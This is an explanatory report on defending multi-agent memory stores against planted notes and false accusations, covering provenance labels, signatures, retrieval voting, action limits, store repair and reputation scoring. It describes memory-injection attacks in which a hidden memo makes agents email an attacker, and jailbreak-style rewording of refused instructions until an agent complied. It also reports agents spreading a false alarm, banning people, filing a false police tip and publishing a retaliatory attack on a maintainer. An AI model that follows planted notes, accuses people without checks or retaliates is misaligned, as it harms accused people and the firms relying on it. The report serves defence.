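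Influence is hard to estimate. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything in the context, which misses no recorded parent but labels many harmless notes as outside material. A language model can estimate the weights more finely, but this takes an extra model call for each note and can lose labels. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the weight is 0.9 at the first summary and falls by 30% with each later one. By the fifth summary it is $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$, so a threshold of 0.3 would drop the label. When no parent passes the threshold, the software treats the note as trusted. A firm can reverse this default if it accepts more false alarms.

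The genuine warning about Tarn Valley would also get an outside label, because the instance wrote it after reading the forged email. Discarding all notes with that label would lose many of the most useful warnings. MemLineage still lets agents read these notes, but uses the label to restrict agents' actions based on them.

Ouyang and Hou tested the system on three attacks. Digital signatures alone stopped only the attack in which an unknown party wrote to the store. They failed when the attacker got a note in through an accepted route and when an agent had rewritten the planted content. Signatures combined with inherited labels stopped all three. Because the agents followed a script, the test confirms that the mechanism works as designed but cannot show how often it would work in practice.

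MemLineage was also tested with live models, which summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. gpt-5.3-codex took the unsafe action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

### Checking a note again before sharing it

MAPLE-Guard, a system by Xiong and colleagues, checks notes at several stages. It gives each note a risk score from 0 to 1 based on eight signs, such as an outside source, a claim that the note has been verified, or instructions on which answer to choose. The note's source and its history of passing between agents make up 44% of the score. The system can reject a new note, save it with a notice that it is unverified, or quarantine it, which keeps it on record but prevents agents from retrieving it.

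A risk of 0.34 is enough to stop a note from moving from one agent's memory into the shared store, while the main limit for retrieval is 0.48. The stricter limit makes sense because more agents will read a shared note, and its author can still use it while it stays private.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether the extra checks help by comparing the full system with a version that used the same risk score only at retrieval. On AppWorld, the simulated apps, with teams running Gemma, the average rate of successful defence was 88.4% for the full system and 65.0% for the retrieval-only version. Honest agents both retrieved a planted note and failed the task 0.1% of the time with the full system and 21.6% of the time with the retrieval-only version. Adding the full system to PIGuard improved defence by 4.8 and 14.2 percentage points on two other benchmarks, so the two approaches seem to complement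 each other.

These results rely on feedback that a firm often lacks. After each task, the benchmark marked the answer right or wrong. MAPLE-Guard then added 0.03 to its trust score for every note the agents had used if the answer was right, or subtracted 0.05 if it was wrong. At the pump firm, nobody may know for weeks whether a payment went to the right account. The rule also raises trust in a false note that happened to be in use during a successful task, which is the weakness that Ahn and Chang's hostile agent exploited.

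### What a signature proves

A signature is a code that software computes from a note and a secret key. The code no longer matches if someone changes the note, and nobody can produce a valid code for a new note without the key. The system in *SMSR* signs each note together with its session and time, and ignores unsigned notes at retrieval.

In tests on 15 questions about an invented company's policies, checking signatures cut the success rate of attackers who wrote directly to the database from between 93% and 100% to zero. Attackers who used the agent normally still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, because their notes had valid signatures.

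A signature can prove who wrote a note, but it doesn't prove that the note is true. In *SMSR*'s design, the server signs everything with a single key, so the signature doesn't identify the individual writer. MemLineage gives each user, agent and tool its own key, which is more useful when a firm has to find everything that one compromised agent wrote.

Checking a signature takes less than a millionth of a second and did not reduce the agent's performance on ordinary questions. The main drawback is that in *SMSR*, changing the firm's keys makes all earlier notes invalid, including the warnings. The firm can avoid this by signing old notes again with the new key, but it should first check their signatures with the old key, or it may sign a note that someone has altered.

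### Ranking and voting at retrieval

A search can rank notes by their source as well as their relevance. MAPLE-Guard adds points for trust and past usefulness and subtracts points for risk, so a suspicious note has to be more relevant than a trusted one to rank equally. This can push planted notes out of the results, but it also puts new contributors at a disadvantage. If only a recently added agent has seen a forged email, its warning could rank too low for other agents to find.

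Another approach is to look for agreement between notes. *SMSR* does this by answering each question five times. It finds the 20 signed notes most relevant to the question, and for each answer the agent uses only five of them, drawn at random. A second model then classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer from the most common class.

Suppose $t$ of the $m$ candidate notes are planted and each draw contains $k$ notes. The chance that a draw contains no planted note is

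$$p = \binom{m-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}.$$

With one planted note among 20 and five notes per draw, $p = 0.75$. The attacker needs a majority, so at least three of the five draws have to contain the planted note. The chance of that is

$$\delta = \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} (1-p)^i p^{5-i} \approx 0.104.$$

*SMSR* certifies that one planted note among the 20 candidates can win a majority at most 10.4% of the time, even if the agent believes the note every time it appears. This limit rises quickly with more planted notes or a smaller store.

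| Candidate notes | Planted among them | Certified limit | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | Not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

To keep the limit at 10% or below, the system needs 21 candidates for one planted note, 39 for two and 57 for three. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing how many planted notes could be among the candidates. Limits on how much each user can write and a check for near-duplicates help keep that number down, but one attacker with many accounts could get around the per-user limits.

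The guarantee also assumes that the second model classifies the answers correctly. The tests used scenarios with a known right answer and a known malicious one, whereas a firm would often have neither. The proof covers only outright majorities. If the five answers split two, two and one, the attacker's answer could tie for first.

Grouping answers by meaning is important because honest answers vary in wording, while answers based on a planted claim tend to repeat the claim's wording. In a small test of 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the system counted identical wordings, and 13.3% of the time when it grouped answers from the same runs by meaning.

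In a more realistic test, the attacker only chatted with the agent, and the agent saved the false claim itself. *SMSR* reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%, but it requires ten model calls for each question instead of one. The agent also answered fewer ordinary questions correctly, 85% instead of 90%, because each draw leaves out most of the relevant notes.

For the pump firm, voting has another drawback that the tests did not measure. A single genuine warning among 20 notes is as easy to outvote as a single planted note. By the same calculation, the genuine warning would appear in at least three of the five draws only 10.4% of the time. Voting therefore suits facts that many notes repeat, such as the account a supplier has used for years, but not the first report of a fraud.

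*SMSR* also tested an imitation of A-MemGuard, an earlier defence that compares the agent's answers with and without its notes and discards the notes if the answers differ. The attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against the imitation and 8.0% against *SMSR* in the same store, but A-MemGuard has no guarantee. The imitation did well because the model could not have known the invented company's policies, so almost any claim from memory looked suspicious, as would a true warning about last week's forged email.

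### Checking the claim at its source

An agent can avoid relying on a note's author by checking the claim itself. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a system that works this way. When Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, saves a fact about a software project, it also saves references to the lines of code that support the fact. For example, a note might record that three files must contain the same version number, and point to the line in each.

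Before using the note, the agent looks up those lines in the current version of the code. If they support the note, the agent can save it again with a new date. If they contradict it or no longer exist, the agent should save a corrected version. GitHub chose this method partly because checking a few lines takes much less work than continuously cleaning the whole store. GitHub also allows notes to come only from work by people with permission to change the project, and lets agents use them only within that project.

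GitHub tested the system by planting notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the notes, but it does not give the number of cases. The planted errors were also fairly easy to detect. A harder test would plant false conclusions supported by real lines, or change the code as well as the notes. The software only prompts the agent to check, so a firm that needs certainty should make the software require the check.

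The notes seem useful. In a comparison, real developers accepted 90% of Copilot's proposed code changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. This shows the value of the whole memory system, but not how much the checks contributed. In March 2026, GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced that individual subscribers would get the feature automatically.

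Notes about code are unusually easy to check because the evidence is in the same place as the agent's work. To check a claim about Tarn Valley's bank account, someone has to ring the supplier. The firm can't do that for every note on every invoice, so it should reserve calls for decisions that would be expensive to get wrong. The agent can check minor claims, such as a late delivery, against the delivery record.

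Copilot's notes also expire after 28 days, according to GitHub (2026). Expiry removes outdated facts and limits how long a planted note can last, though an agent that finds a note useful can renew it. A 28-day limit may be too short for supplier warnings. If the firm orders from Tarn Valley every two months, the warning would expire before the next instance needed it.

### Limiting what a note can trigger

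The last chance to stop a planted note is when the agent tries to act on it, and Leong's experiments show why this step needs its own test. A hidden memo told agents to forward all outgoing email to an outside address. Agents read the memo in one session, and three sessions later they got a request to review stored policies and draft a project update.

Of 29 models, 7 sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 more did so at least once. A model can appear safe because the test gave it no reason to act. GPT-5.4 never emailed the attacker in 40 runs, but it sent almost no email at all, because the request was only for a draft. When Leong supplied the text and asked the model to send it, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs.

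Leong also compared six defences on nine open models, all of which stored the instruction every time. Adding security rules to the agent's standing instructions did little, and the attack still succeeded in 77.8% of runs. The only effective defence was removing the tool that reads saved notes, which reduced the attack's success rate to zero for eight of the nine models but also removes most of the benefit of having notes. In further tests, three models found the original memo again and followed it in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs, despite this defence.

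Limits on specific actions are less drastic. When an agent tries a sensitive action, MemLineage checks which notes support each detail. The firm sets rules for which sources may supply which details. For example, the rules could allow a payment's account number to come from a trusted bill but not from an outside document. If the source is not acceptable, the software can block the action, ask a person, remove the suspicious notes and let the agent try again, or replace the detail with one from an approved source.

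Ouyang and Hou tried these responses on six banking tasks with an attack on each. Without a defence, the attack succeeded once and the agent completed two of the six tasks. Each response they tested stopped every attack. The agent completed four tasks when the defence refused or removed notes, and five when it replaced the details. In a harsher version, the agent trusted whatever its tools returned. The attack then succeeded on all six tasks without a defence and on none with MemLineage.

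Replacing the details worked well partly because the test supplied the correct bill as a trusted source. The pump firm would need an equally reliable source, such as a supplier record that only a buyer can change.

An agent that believes a false warning could stop ordering from Tarn Valley even if its payments were limited. The firm should therefore treat dropping a supplier as a sensitive action too, and ask a buyer to approve it. But buyers who get dozens of approval requests a day may start to approve them without reading them.

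### Testing with planted notes and genuine warnings

The made-up facts that reveal the routes into a store can also measure its defences. On a copy of its system, the firm can send 100 harmless marked notes through the routes an outsider could use. It should also enter 100 realistic warnings about fictitious suppliers, written by the agents and buyers who would normally write them. It then counts how many of each get through every stage. These results are invented:

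| Stage | Planted notes remaining | Genuine warnings remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Entered | 100 | 100 |
| Saved with the meaning intact | 40 | 94 |
| Retrieved for a relevant task | 22 | 80 |
| Acted on | 3 | 76 |

Here the defences stop 97 of the planted notes but also lose 24 of the genuine warnings. Most of these (14) are lost at retrieval, so the firm should look at its search and ranking before it relaxes the filter. Running the same test with one defence switched off at a time shows what each contributes. It also reveals a defence that blocks many warnings but stops only planted notes that a later check would have caught.

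Each task must give the agent a real chance to take the harmless action requested in its planted note, or the result will be as misleading as GPT-5.4's 40 safe runs. Someone who knows how the defences work should write some of the planted notes and try to get past them. The warnings should include awkward cases, such as a first report from a new agent or a note that quotes a forged email.

A perfect score does not prove that the risk is zero. If no attack succeeds in $n$ independent trials, the upper end of a standard 95% interval for the true rate is about

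$$\frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}.$$

That is 16% for 20 trials and 3.7% for 100. The firm should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, because a newer one may be less safe. In Leong's tests, GPT-5 sent the email to the attacker in 1 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.1 did so in all 10.

### Tracing and repairing a bad entry

Suppose the pump firm discovers that the freight contractor's agent was hostile and that its note about Tarn Valley's new account was false. By then, the overnight process has merged the note into a summary, and several instances have read that summary. The firm can repair the store in six steps:

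1. Put the note in quarantine so that no instance can retrieve it, but keep it for investigators. Amazon's hosted agent memory marks outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them, according to AWS. MemLineage adds a signed record of each removal, so an intruder can't quietly delete evidence.
2. Follow the links from the note to every summary, skill or other note that has it as a parent, then to their descendants. Search by meaning as well, because some copies may have no recorded link.
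3. Quarantine all of these, along with the email or document that the false claim came from. Otherwise an agent may read the source again and save the same claim, or act on it directly, as three of Leong's models did.
4. Use the retrieval log to list every instance that had one of these notes in its context, and have a buyer check the payments and orders that followed.
5. Write new summaries from the original records that remain. Deleting one sentence from the old summary is not enough, since the false claim may have influenced the rest, as with the word "resolved" in the Tarn Valley summary.
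6. Start a new instance on a Tarn Valley invoice and confirm that the false claim no longer appears and that the genuine warning from March does.

If the software counts everything in an agent's context as a parent, the second step may return hundreds of notes, most of them harmless. The firm should still quarantine them all, then release the ones it can rebuild from clean records or confirm at their source. It should check warnings first, because agents must work without any genuine ones until they are released.

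Restoring the whole store to the day before the false note arrived would be faster, but it would erase every genuine warning written since. If the firm has to do this because it can't trace the damage, it should quarantine the newer notes and check each one before putting it back. The restored copy also needs checking, because the attacker may have planted other notes before the one the firm found.

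## Deciding how much weight an accusation deserves

The pump firm can start repairing the store once it knows that a note is false, but when a warning first arrives, the firm usually doesn't know whether it is true. An attacker can exploit this by accusing an honest supplier, so that the firm stops ordering from it as a precaution. Most of the harm falls on the supplier, which cannot read the store and may never learn why it lost the orders.

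### A false alarm, a ban list and a shared mistake

After watching Doug warn Mira, Shapira and colleagues tested whether Ash would pass on a false accusation just as readily. A researcher posed as Ash's owner, Chris, and told Ash that someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. The name means "Haman the Wicked", after the villain of the Book of Esther. The impostor asked Ash to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list and other people too. It also tried to post on Moltbook, and failed only because the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several recipients were asking the researcher about the message.

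In another test from the same study, an agent refused to post a fake system update that told other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address, after it decoded the hidden instructions and recognised an attack. The alarm about Haman Harasha looked like an urgent request from the owner about a danger to people. It had nothing hidden in it, and Ash's only evidence for the danger was the message itself.

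A researcher got Ash to enforce a ban list without posing as the owner. The researcher first persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit it. Later the researcher added a table of banned members with alleged offences, such as violence or privacy violations, and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team.

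Ash's memory file held only a link, so the file did not change when the table appeared in the linked document, and a signature on the file would still have been valid. A store should therefore keep a dated copy of any document that a note relies on, and treat each new version as a new note by whoever edited it. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

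Doug and Mira asked their owner Andy's Discord account whether an impostor had taken it over. They also compared conclusions with each other, and one called the other's agreement "good redundancy". But the agreement added no evidence, because both conclusions rested on the same reply, which would have misled both agents if it had been false.

The researcher who had raised the alarm by email while posing as the real Andy then offered other proof, such as a photograph. Doug answered, "You're offering authentication methods you control." That is a sound reason to distrust a stranger's proof, but a real owner who had lost the account could not have convinced the agents either, because nobody had agreed beforehand on another way to confirm the owner's identity.

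### False accusations that nobody planted

An agent can make a false accusation without an attacker. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a test in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about this on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later.

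An agent may also accuse someone who has got in its way. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to a widely used Python library, and Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published an 1,100-word attack on him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that he could not tell whether the agent's operator had told it to retaliate. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes the case as a sign that autonomous systems can now use information against individuals to achieve their goals.

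Anyone who reads a warning should therefore look at earlier dealings between the accuser and the accused. Suppose the pump firm has just turned down a contractor's agent on a buyer's advice. If that agent then complains about the buyer, the complaint may be true, but it needs support from a record the agent didn't write.

### How many flagged suppliers are dishonest

Suppose the pump firm has 1,000 suppliers, 10 of them dishonest. Its agents flag a dishonest supplier with probability 0.8 and an honest one with probability 0.02. These numbers are invented, but they describe fairly good agents, which wrongly accuse only one honest supplier in fifty. On average, the agents flag $10 \times 0.8 = 8$ dishonest suppliers and $990 \times 0.02 = 19.8$ honest ones. The share of flagged suppliers that are dishonest is

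$$\frac{8}{8 + 19.8} \approx 29\%.$$

Most flagged suppliers are honest, because honest suppliers are so common that the agents wrongly flag more of them than they correctly flag dishonest ones. The flag is still useful, since a flagged supplier has a 29% chance of being dishonest, compared with 1% for suppliers overall. But a firm that drops every flagged supplier loses about 20 honest ones to get rid of 8 dishonest ones.

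Now suppose an attacker adds false warnings about 10 honest suppliers that the agents had not flagged. The share falls to

$$\frac{8}{8 + 19.8 + 10} \approx 21\%.$$

The harm from this attack depends on how the firm responds to a flag. If a buyer phones every flagged supplier, the attack adds ten phone calls, but if the firm drops them all, another ten honest companies lose a customer.

The result also depends heavily on how common dishonesty is. With 50 dishonest suppliers instead of 10, the share without an attack would be 68%. The firm can estimate its own figures by investigating each warning and recording the outcome. If it drops flagged suppliers without checking, it never finds out how many were honest, and its agents may appear more accurate than they are.

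### When a second report adds anything

Suppose two agents judge each supplier independently, with the same error rates, and no attacker is involved. Both flag a dishonest supplier with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and an honest one with probability $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. Among suppliers with two flags, the dishonest share is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.64}{10 \times 0.64 + 990 \times 0.0004} = \frac{6.4}{6.796} \approx 94\%.$$

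If the second flag is only a copy of the first, the share stays at 29%, however many copies the store holds.

Two reports can also share a mistake even if neither author copied the other. If a forger emails two firms in Tarn Valley's name, each firm may report a fraudulent email "from Tarn Valley". The reports have different authors and cite different emails, but both firms have accused the wrong company.

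In practice, two reports are often partly independent. Let $q$ be the probability of a flag, which is 0.8 for a dishonest supplier and 0.02 for an honest one. Let $c$ be the probability that a second flag automatically follows the first, through copying or a shared cause. Otherwise the second agent judges independently. The probability of two flags is then

$$q\,[\,c + (1-c)\,q\,].$$

| Chance that the second flag just follows the first | Dishonest share of suppliers with two flags |
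|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 100% | 29% |

Even a 10% chance of repetition weakens the evidence considerably, because two independent mistakes about the same honest supplier are so rare that a few repeated mistakes soon outnumber them. Deliberate repetition is worse. If an attacker files two warnings under different names about each of ten honest suppliers, the share of suppliers with two warnings who are actually dishonest falls from 94% to 38%.

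When an instance acts on a warning, it can also leave an entry that looks like fresh evidence. Another instance that finds "order to Tarn Valley on hold" may take it as a further bad sign, although nobody has observed anything new.

The firm should therefore count original observations instead of notes. If each note cites its evidence, software can trace the notes to their sources and count all those that rest on email M-2217 as one. For any two of the remaining reports, a reader should ask whether either author had seen the other's note, whether both authors used the same channel to check, and whether one event could explain both reports.

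A reply from the accused can be as uninformative as the one from Andy's Discord account. The firm learns nothing from a supplier's denial if honest and dishonest suppliers would both deny the charge.

### From looking closer to refusing

At 29%, a warning is too strong to ignore and too weak to justify dropping a supplier. The firm can choose from several responses in between:

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost if the supplier is honest | Risk if it is dishonest |
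|---|---|---|---|
| Look closer: the instance reads the records behind the warning | Any warning, even an anonymous one | A few seconds | The records may not show the fraud |
| Ask for proof: a buyer rings the number on the contract | A specific claim, or any change of bank details | A short call | The supplier may have false proof ready |
| Delay: the firm holds the disputed payment or order until a set date | One report with records behind it, or no answer to the request for proof | Late payment or late parts | The supplier has time to try another method |
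| Tell a person: a buyer gets the warning, the records and the supplier's answer | Conflicting evidence, or a next step that is hard to undo | The buyer may stay suspicious | The buyer may be slow, or approve without reading |
| Refuse: a buyer stops the payment or drops the supplier | Independent reports of different events, or a failed request for proof | Lost business and a damaged name | The supplier may return under a new name |

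The firm does not have to follow the table's rows in order. An instance should go straight to a person if it would otherwise have to take an irreversible step.

A simple calculation helps to set the thresholds. Let $p$ be the probability that the supplier is dishonest, $C$ the cost of a response if it is honest, and $L$ the loss that the response prevents if it is dishonest. The response is worthwhile when $pL > (1-p)C$, which means

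$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Say a £20,000 payment is at risk and a phone call that would stop the fraud costs £10. The call is worthwhile when $p$ is above 0.05%. That is far below the 1% of all suppliers who are dishonest, so the firm should ring about any change of bank details, even without a warning.

Suppose dropping an honest supplier would cost the firm £5,000 and the supplier £55,000, for a total of £60,000. The threshold is then $60{,}000 / 80{,}000 = 75\%$, so one flag would not be enough but two independent flags would. If the firm ignored the supplier's loss, the threshold would be 20%, and the firm would drop suppliers after a single flag even though 71% of those suppliers were honest.

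The threshold for refusing is higher when milder responses are available. If phone calls already stop nine frauds in ten, dropping the supplier prevents an average further loss of only £2,000. The threshold then rises to $60{,}000 / 62{,}000 \approx 97\%$, so even two independent flags, at 94%, are not enough.

The threshold drops to about 3% if a warning concerns counterfeit bolts that could burst a pump and cause £2 million of damage. Nobody can tell over the phone whether a bolt is sound, so one credible report is enough to keep the bolts out of production until somebody has tested them. The firm can do that without dropping the supplier.

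A hold on payments to a supplier should end on a set date unless a buyer renews it, because late payments can put a small supplier in difficulty, which may be all an attacker wants. A new note citing the same evidence should not start another hold.

Telling outsiders is a much bigger step than telling the firm's own buyer. Once Ash had emailed its contacts, it could not take the message back. An instance should not send an accusation to other firms, the public or the police unless a person approves it. The rule could allow an exception for immediate danger, but the false alarm about Haman Harasha also described an emergency. Even in an emergency, the instance should first try a known contact inside the firm.

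### Blacklists that nobody decided to keep

Warnings about people can add up to a blacklist even if nobody set out to create one. In *AI Gossip*, Krueger and Osler (2025) argue that chatbots can gossip, which they define as sharing something juicy about an absent third party, usually an alleged breach of a norm. Many warnings in a shared store would fit that definition. When people gossip, a listener may object that even a difficult colleague wouldn't do such a thing. Krueger and Osler think chatbots lack this check, and call gossip between them "feral". They fear it could put people on a "soft" blacklist, where employers avoid them and they never learn why.

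Krueger and Osler's main example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote in 2023 about a disturbing conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing. Chatbots from other companies later described him with hostility, and Meta's Llama 3 ended a long complaint with "I hate Kevin Roose". Articles about the Bing conversation had probably entered the models' training data. Krueger and Osler believe the criticisms did not come from human writers, but so many people discussed the article that a human source is hard to rule out. The case is therefore weak evidence that chatbots passed a bad reputation to one another.

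A shared store would make this much easier. If one instance writes that a salesperson is evasive, every later instance that deals with that salesperson can read the note. "Feral" is too strong a word for all the agents, since Doug and Mira quickly doubted the email about Andy. But Ash passed on a serious accusation without checking it.

Unlike gossip, stored notes are easy for a firm to search. The pump firm could regularly list everyone accused in its stored notes, including people who appear only in summaries, and ask a buyer to justify or remove each entry.

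### Letting the accused answer

The accused often has evidence that nobody else has. Tarn Valley can show which account its bank has confirmed, or produce a signed receipt for a delivery that an agent reported missing. Suppose 95% of honest suppliers and 10% of dishonest ones can produce convincing proof when a buyer asks. The firm asks all the suppliers with one flag, of whom 29% are dishonest. Among those that produce the proof, the dishonest share is

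$$\frac{8 \times 0.1}{8 \times 0.1 + 19.8 \times 0.95} \approx 4\%.$$

Among those that don't, it is 88%. One request therefore separates the two groups far better than the original warning did. The request works only if the proof is hard to fake, so the firm should decide beforehand what counts as proof and check it through a channel the supplier doesn't control. For a change of bank details, the firm might call a second contact named in the contract.

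A reply from the accused can also limit harm that has already begun. Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that he spent hours on the day of the attack writing his own account. He was unusually well prepared, because he recognised the attack's author as an AI agent and knew how such agents work. "The next thousand people won't be ready", he writes. He could reply because the post was public, whereas a supplier accused in a private store of notes can reply only if the firm tells it about the warning.

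The main objection to telling the accused is that it helps real offenders. The ban-list experiment supports this. Ash refused some of the instructions in the constitution about half the time, but the researcher reworded them, sometimes using Ash's own reasons for refusing, until Ash complied. Similarly, a fraudster who learns which detail gave them away can change it, and may also destroy records or pressure the person who reported them.

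Much of this risk comes from revealing how the firm detected the problem. The firm can tell a supplier what the claim is, when the event supposedly happened and what will happen next, without revealing its detection rules or the reporter's name. If the claim itself would expose the reporter, a buyer who was not involved can see the full evidence and question the supplier.

The case for delaying disclosure also depends on the evidence. Telling every supplier with one flag informs about 20 honest companies and 8 dishonest ones. With two independent flags, nearly all the suppliers informed are dishonest, so the case for waiting is stronger. But the firm is also most likely to refuse these suppliers, and refusal does the most harm if the firm is wrong. A reasonable compromise is to let a named person postpone disclosure until a set date while the firm secures its records, and to hear the supplier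 before any permanent refusal. Indefinite secrecy would also protect an attacker, because a false warning lasts longest if its target never hears of it.

A dishonest supplier could have an agent contest every warning at almost no cost. The firm should therefore keep checking payments by phone while it considers an appeal. Someone other than the buyer who made the first decision should hear the appeal, and any repeat appeal should include new evidence.

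In the Tarn Valley case, the firm should call the supplier at the number on the contract to report the forged email, and tell the sender nothing. Tarn Valley can then warn its other customers.

### Accuracy and correction under data-protection law

People have some legal right to answer notes about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about living people, so Tarn Valley has no rights under it as a company, but a sole trader or a named salesperson does. Firms must keep personal data accurate. People can ask to see what a firm holds on them, require it to correct mistakes, and add a statement if the record is incomplete. If they dispute an entry, they can have the firm restrict its use while it checks. EU countries may limit these rights by law, for example to protect a criminal investigation.

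*Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), applies these rules to AI agents' memory and logs. Firms must design both so that people can exercise their rights. Information, including summaries, that agents will use to draw conclusions or make decisions about people must be up to date and free of contradictions. A careless summary of a supplier's record can therefore be a legal problem if it names a person.

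The GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AEPD counts exclusion among the most extreme of these effects. If an agent barred a sole trader from all future contracts because of a stored warning, the decision could well fall under this rule. This is another reason to leave refusals to a human buyer. AEPD's guidance also asks firms to plan from the start how to reverse some of their agents' actions.

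A firm cannot shift these duties to its agents or blame the complexity of its system. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, states that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy, and warns that complex systems can make it harder for people to exercise their rights. A salesperson may not know that the store of shared notes exists, so the firm has to explain how to ask about it.

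In an append-only log, the firm can add a linked correction and stop agents from retrieving the original entry. If the firm may have to erase personal details, it can keep them in a separate file and put only a reference number in the log. Deleting the file then removes the details without breaking the log. AEPD also warns that logs can turn into excessive surveillance, so the firm shouldn't record every vague suspicion about a named person.

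A correction has to reach everyone who relied on the false note. When a firm corrects personal data, the GDPR requires it to tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. At the pump firm, the retrieval log shows which instances read the note, and a buyer can then release the orders those instances had put on hold.

The correction should also state what was wrong. After the attack on Shambaugh, the news site Ars Technica withdrew an article about it that contained quotations invented by AI. Shambaugh asked the site to give the specific reason, because readers might otherwise have thought that the story itself was false. If an instance had accused Tarn Valley of the forgery, a note reading "warning withdrawn" would leave the same kind of doubt. A better correction would be:

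> The warning that Tarn Valley Fasteners (V-0418) is a scam was wrong. Someone else sent email M-2217 in its name. A buyer has released the two orders we held because of the warning. Keep checking any change of bank details by phone.

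## Combining reviews from many agents

The pump firm can examine accusations one at a time because it gets only a few about each supplier. A public registry may hold hundreds of reviews of one tool, written by agents the firm knows nothing about. The registry combines them into a reputation score, a single number that an instance can look up before using the tool. Cairn, the registry that Chard and colleagues built, is a useful example because they published its formula and tested it against dishonest raters.

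### From reviews to a score

After using or inspecting a tool, an agent gives it a rating $s$ from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), following a written description of each level. The agent also gives the rating a weight $w$, which should be 1 if it used the tool and 0.5 if it only inspected it. The formula does not stop a dishonest agent from claiming a weight of 1 for a tool it never used.

Cairn keeps two totals for each party, $\alpha$ for favourable evidence and $\beta$ for unfavourable evidence. Both start at 1, and each rating adds to them:

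$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + ws, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + w(1-s).$$

A perfect full-weight review adds 1 to $\alpha$, a zero review adds 1 to $\beta$, and a rating of 0.7 adds 0.7 and 0.3. The totals define a Beta distribution, which shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the reviews so far. At $(1,1)$, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The mean of the distribution is

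$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

This method comes from *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) and was designed for online marketplaces. In the paper's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a mean of $8/10 = 0.8$. This is slightly below the observed rate of 0.875 because the starting values act like two imaginary reviews, one good and one bad.

Cairn also makes old evidence fade. If $\Delta t$ days have passed since the last update, it first computes

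$$\alpha \leftarrow 1 + (\alpha - 1)\,e^{-\lambda \Delta t}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow 1 + (\beta - 1)\,e^{-\lambda \Delta t}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{3}.$$

Half of the evidence disappears every three days, so Cairn has a half-life of three days. The amount left is $n = (\alpha - 1) + (\beta - 1)$. Cairn turns this into a confidence $c$ and pulls the score towards 0.5 when confidence is low:

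$$c = \frac{n}{n+3}, \qquad \text{score} = c\,\mu + (1-c)\,\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The 3 in this formula is the shrinkage constant. With a larger constant, a party needs more reviews to move its score away from 0.5. For twenty perfect reviews, $\mu = 21/22 \approx 0.955$ and $c = 20/23 \approx 0.870$, so the score is $0.870 \times 0.955 + 0.130 \times 0.5 \approx 0.90$. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, in which all reviews are fresh and have full weight unless noted otherwise.

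| Reviews of one party | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One zero | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.458 |
| Twenty perfect | 21 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Twenty perfect, then three silent days | 11 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Twenty perfect and ten zero | 21 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Twenty perfect and twenty zero | 21 | 21 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

One malicious review lowers an unknown party's score by only 0.042. But a truthful first report of fraud has just as little effect, so a score is a poor way to pass on an urgent warning.

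The first and last rows have the same score, but nobody has tried one of the parties, while twenty raters called the other harmful. Only the confidence distinguishes them, so an instance should always read both numbers. Cairn returns both when an agent looks up a party by name, and its recommendations leave out any party with a confidence below 0.3.

### When raters lie

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations where agents repeatedly chose a peer, gave it a task and rated the result. Some agents were honest but made mistakes. Others always answered wrongly, praised only their own group, or behaved well for a while and then turned bad. The researchers ran each test 100 times, each with a different random seed, and used a shrinkage constant of 5.

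The scores of error-prone agents ended up an average of 0.017 away from their true accuracy, so a score of 0.8 meant that an agent was right about four times in five. In the collusion tests, the scores remained reliable only while most raters were honest.

Slander, meaning false negative reviews of honest parties, had a similar limit. In the simulation, slanderers gave every peer a zero. The system flagged almost no honest agents as bad while slanderers were a clear minority, but as they approached half of all raters, it flagged nearly all honest agents.

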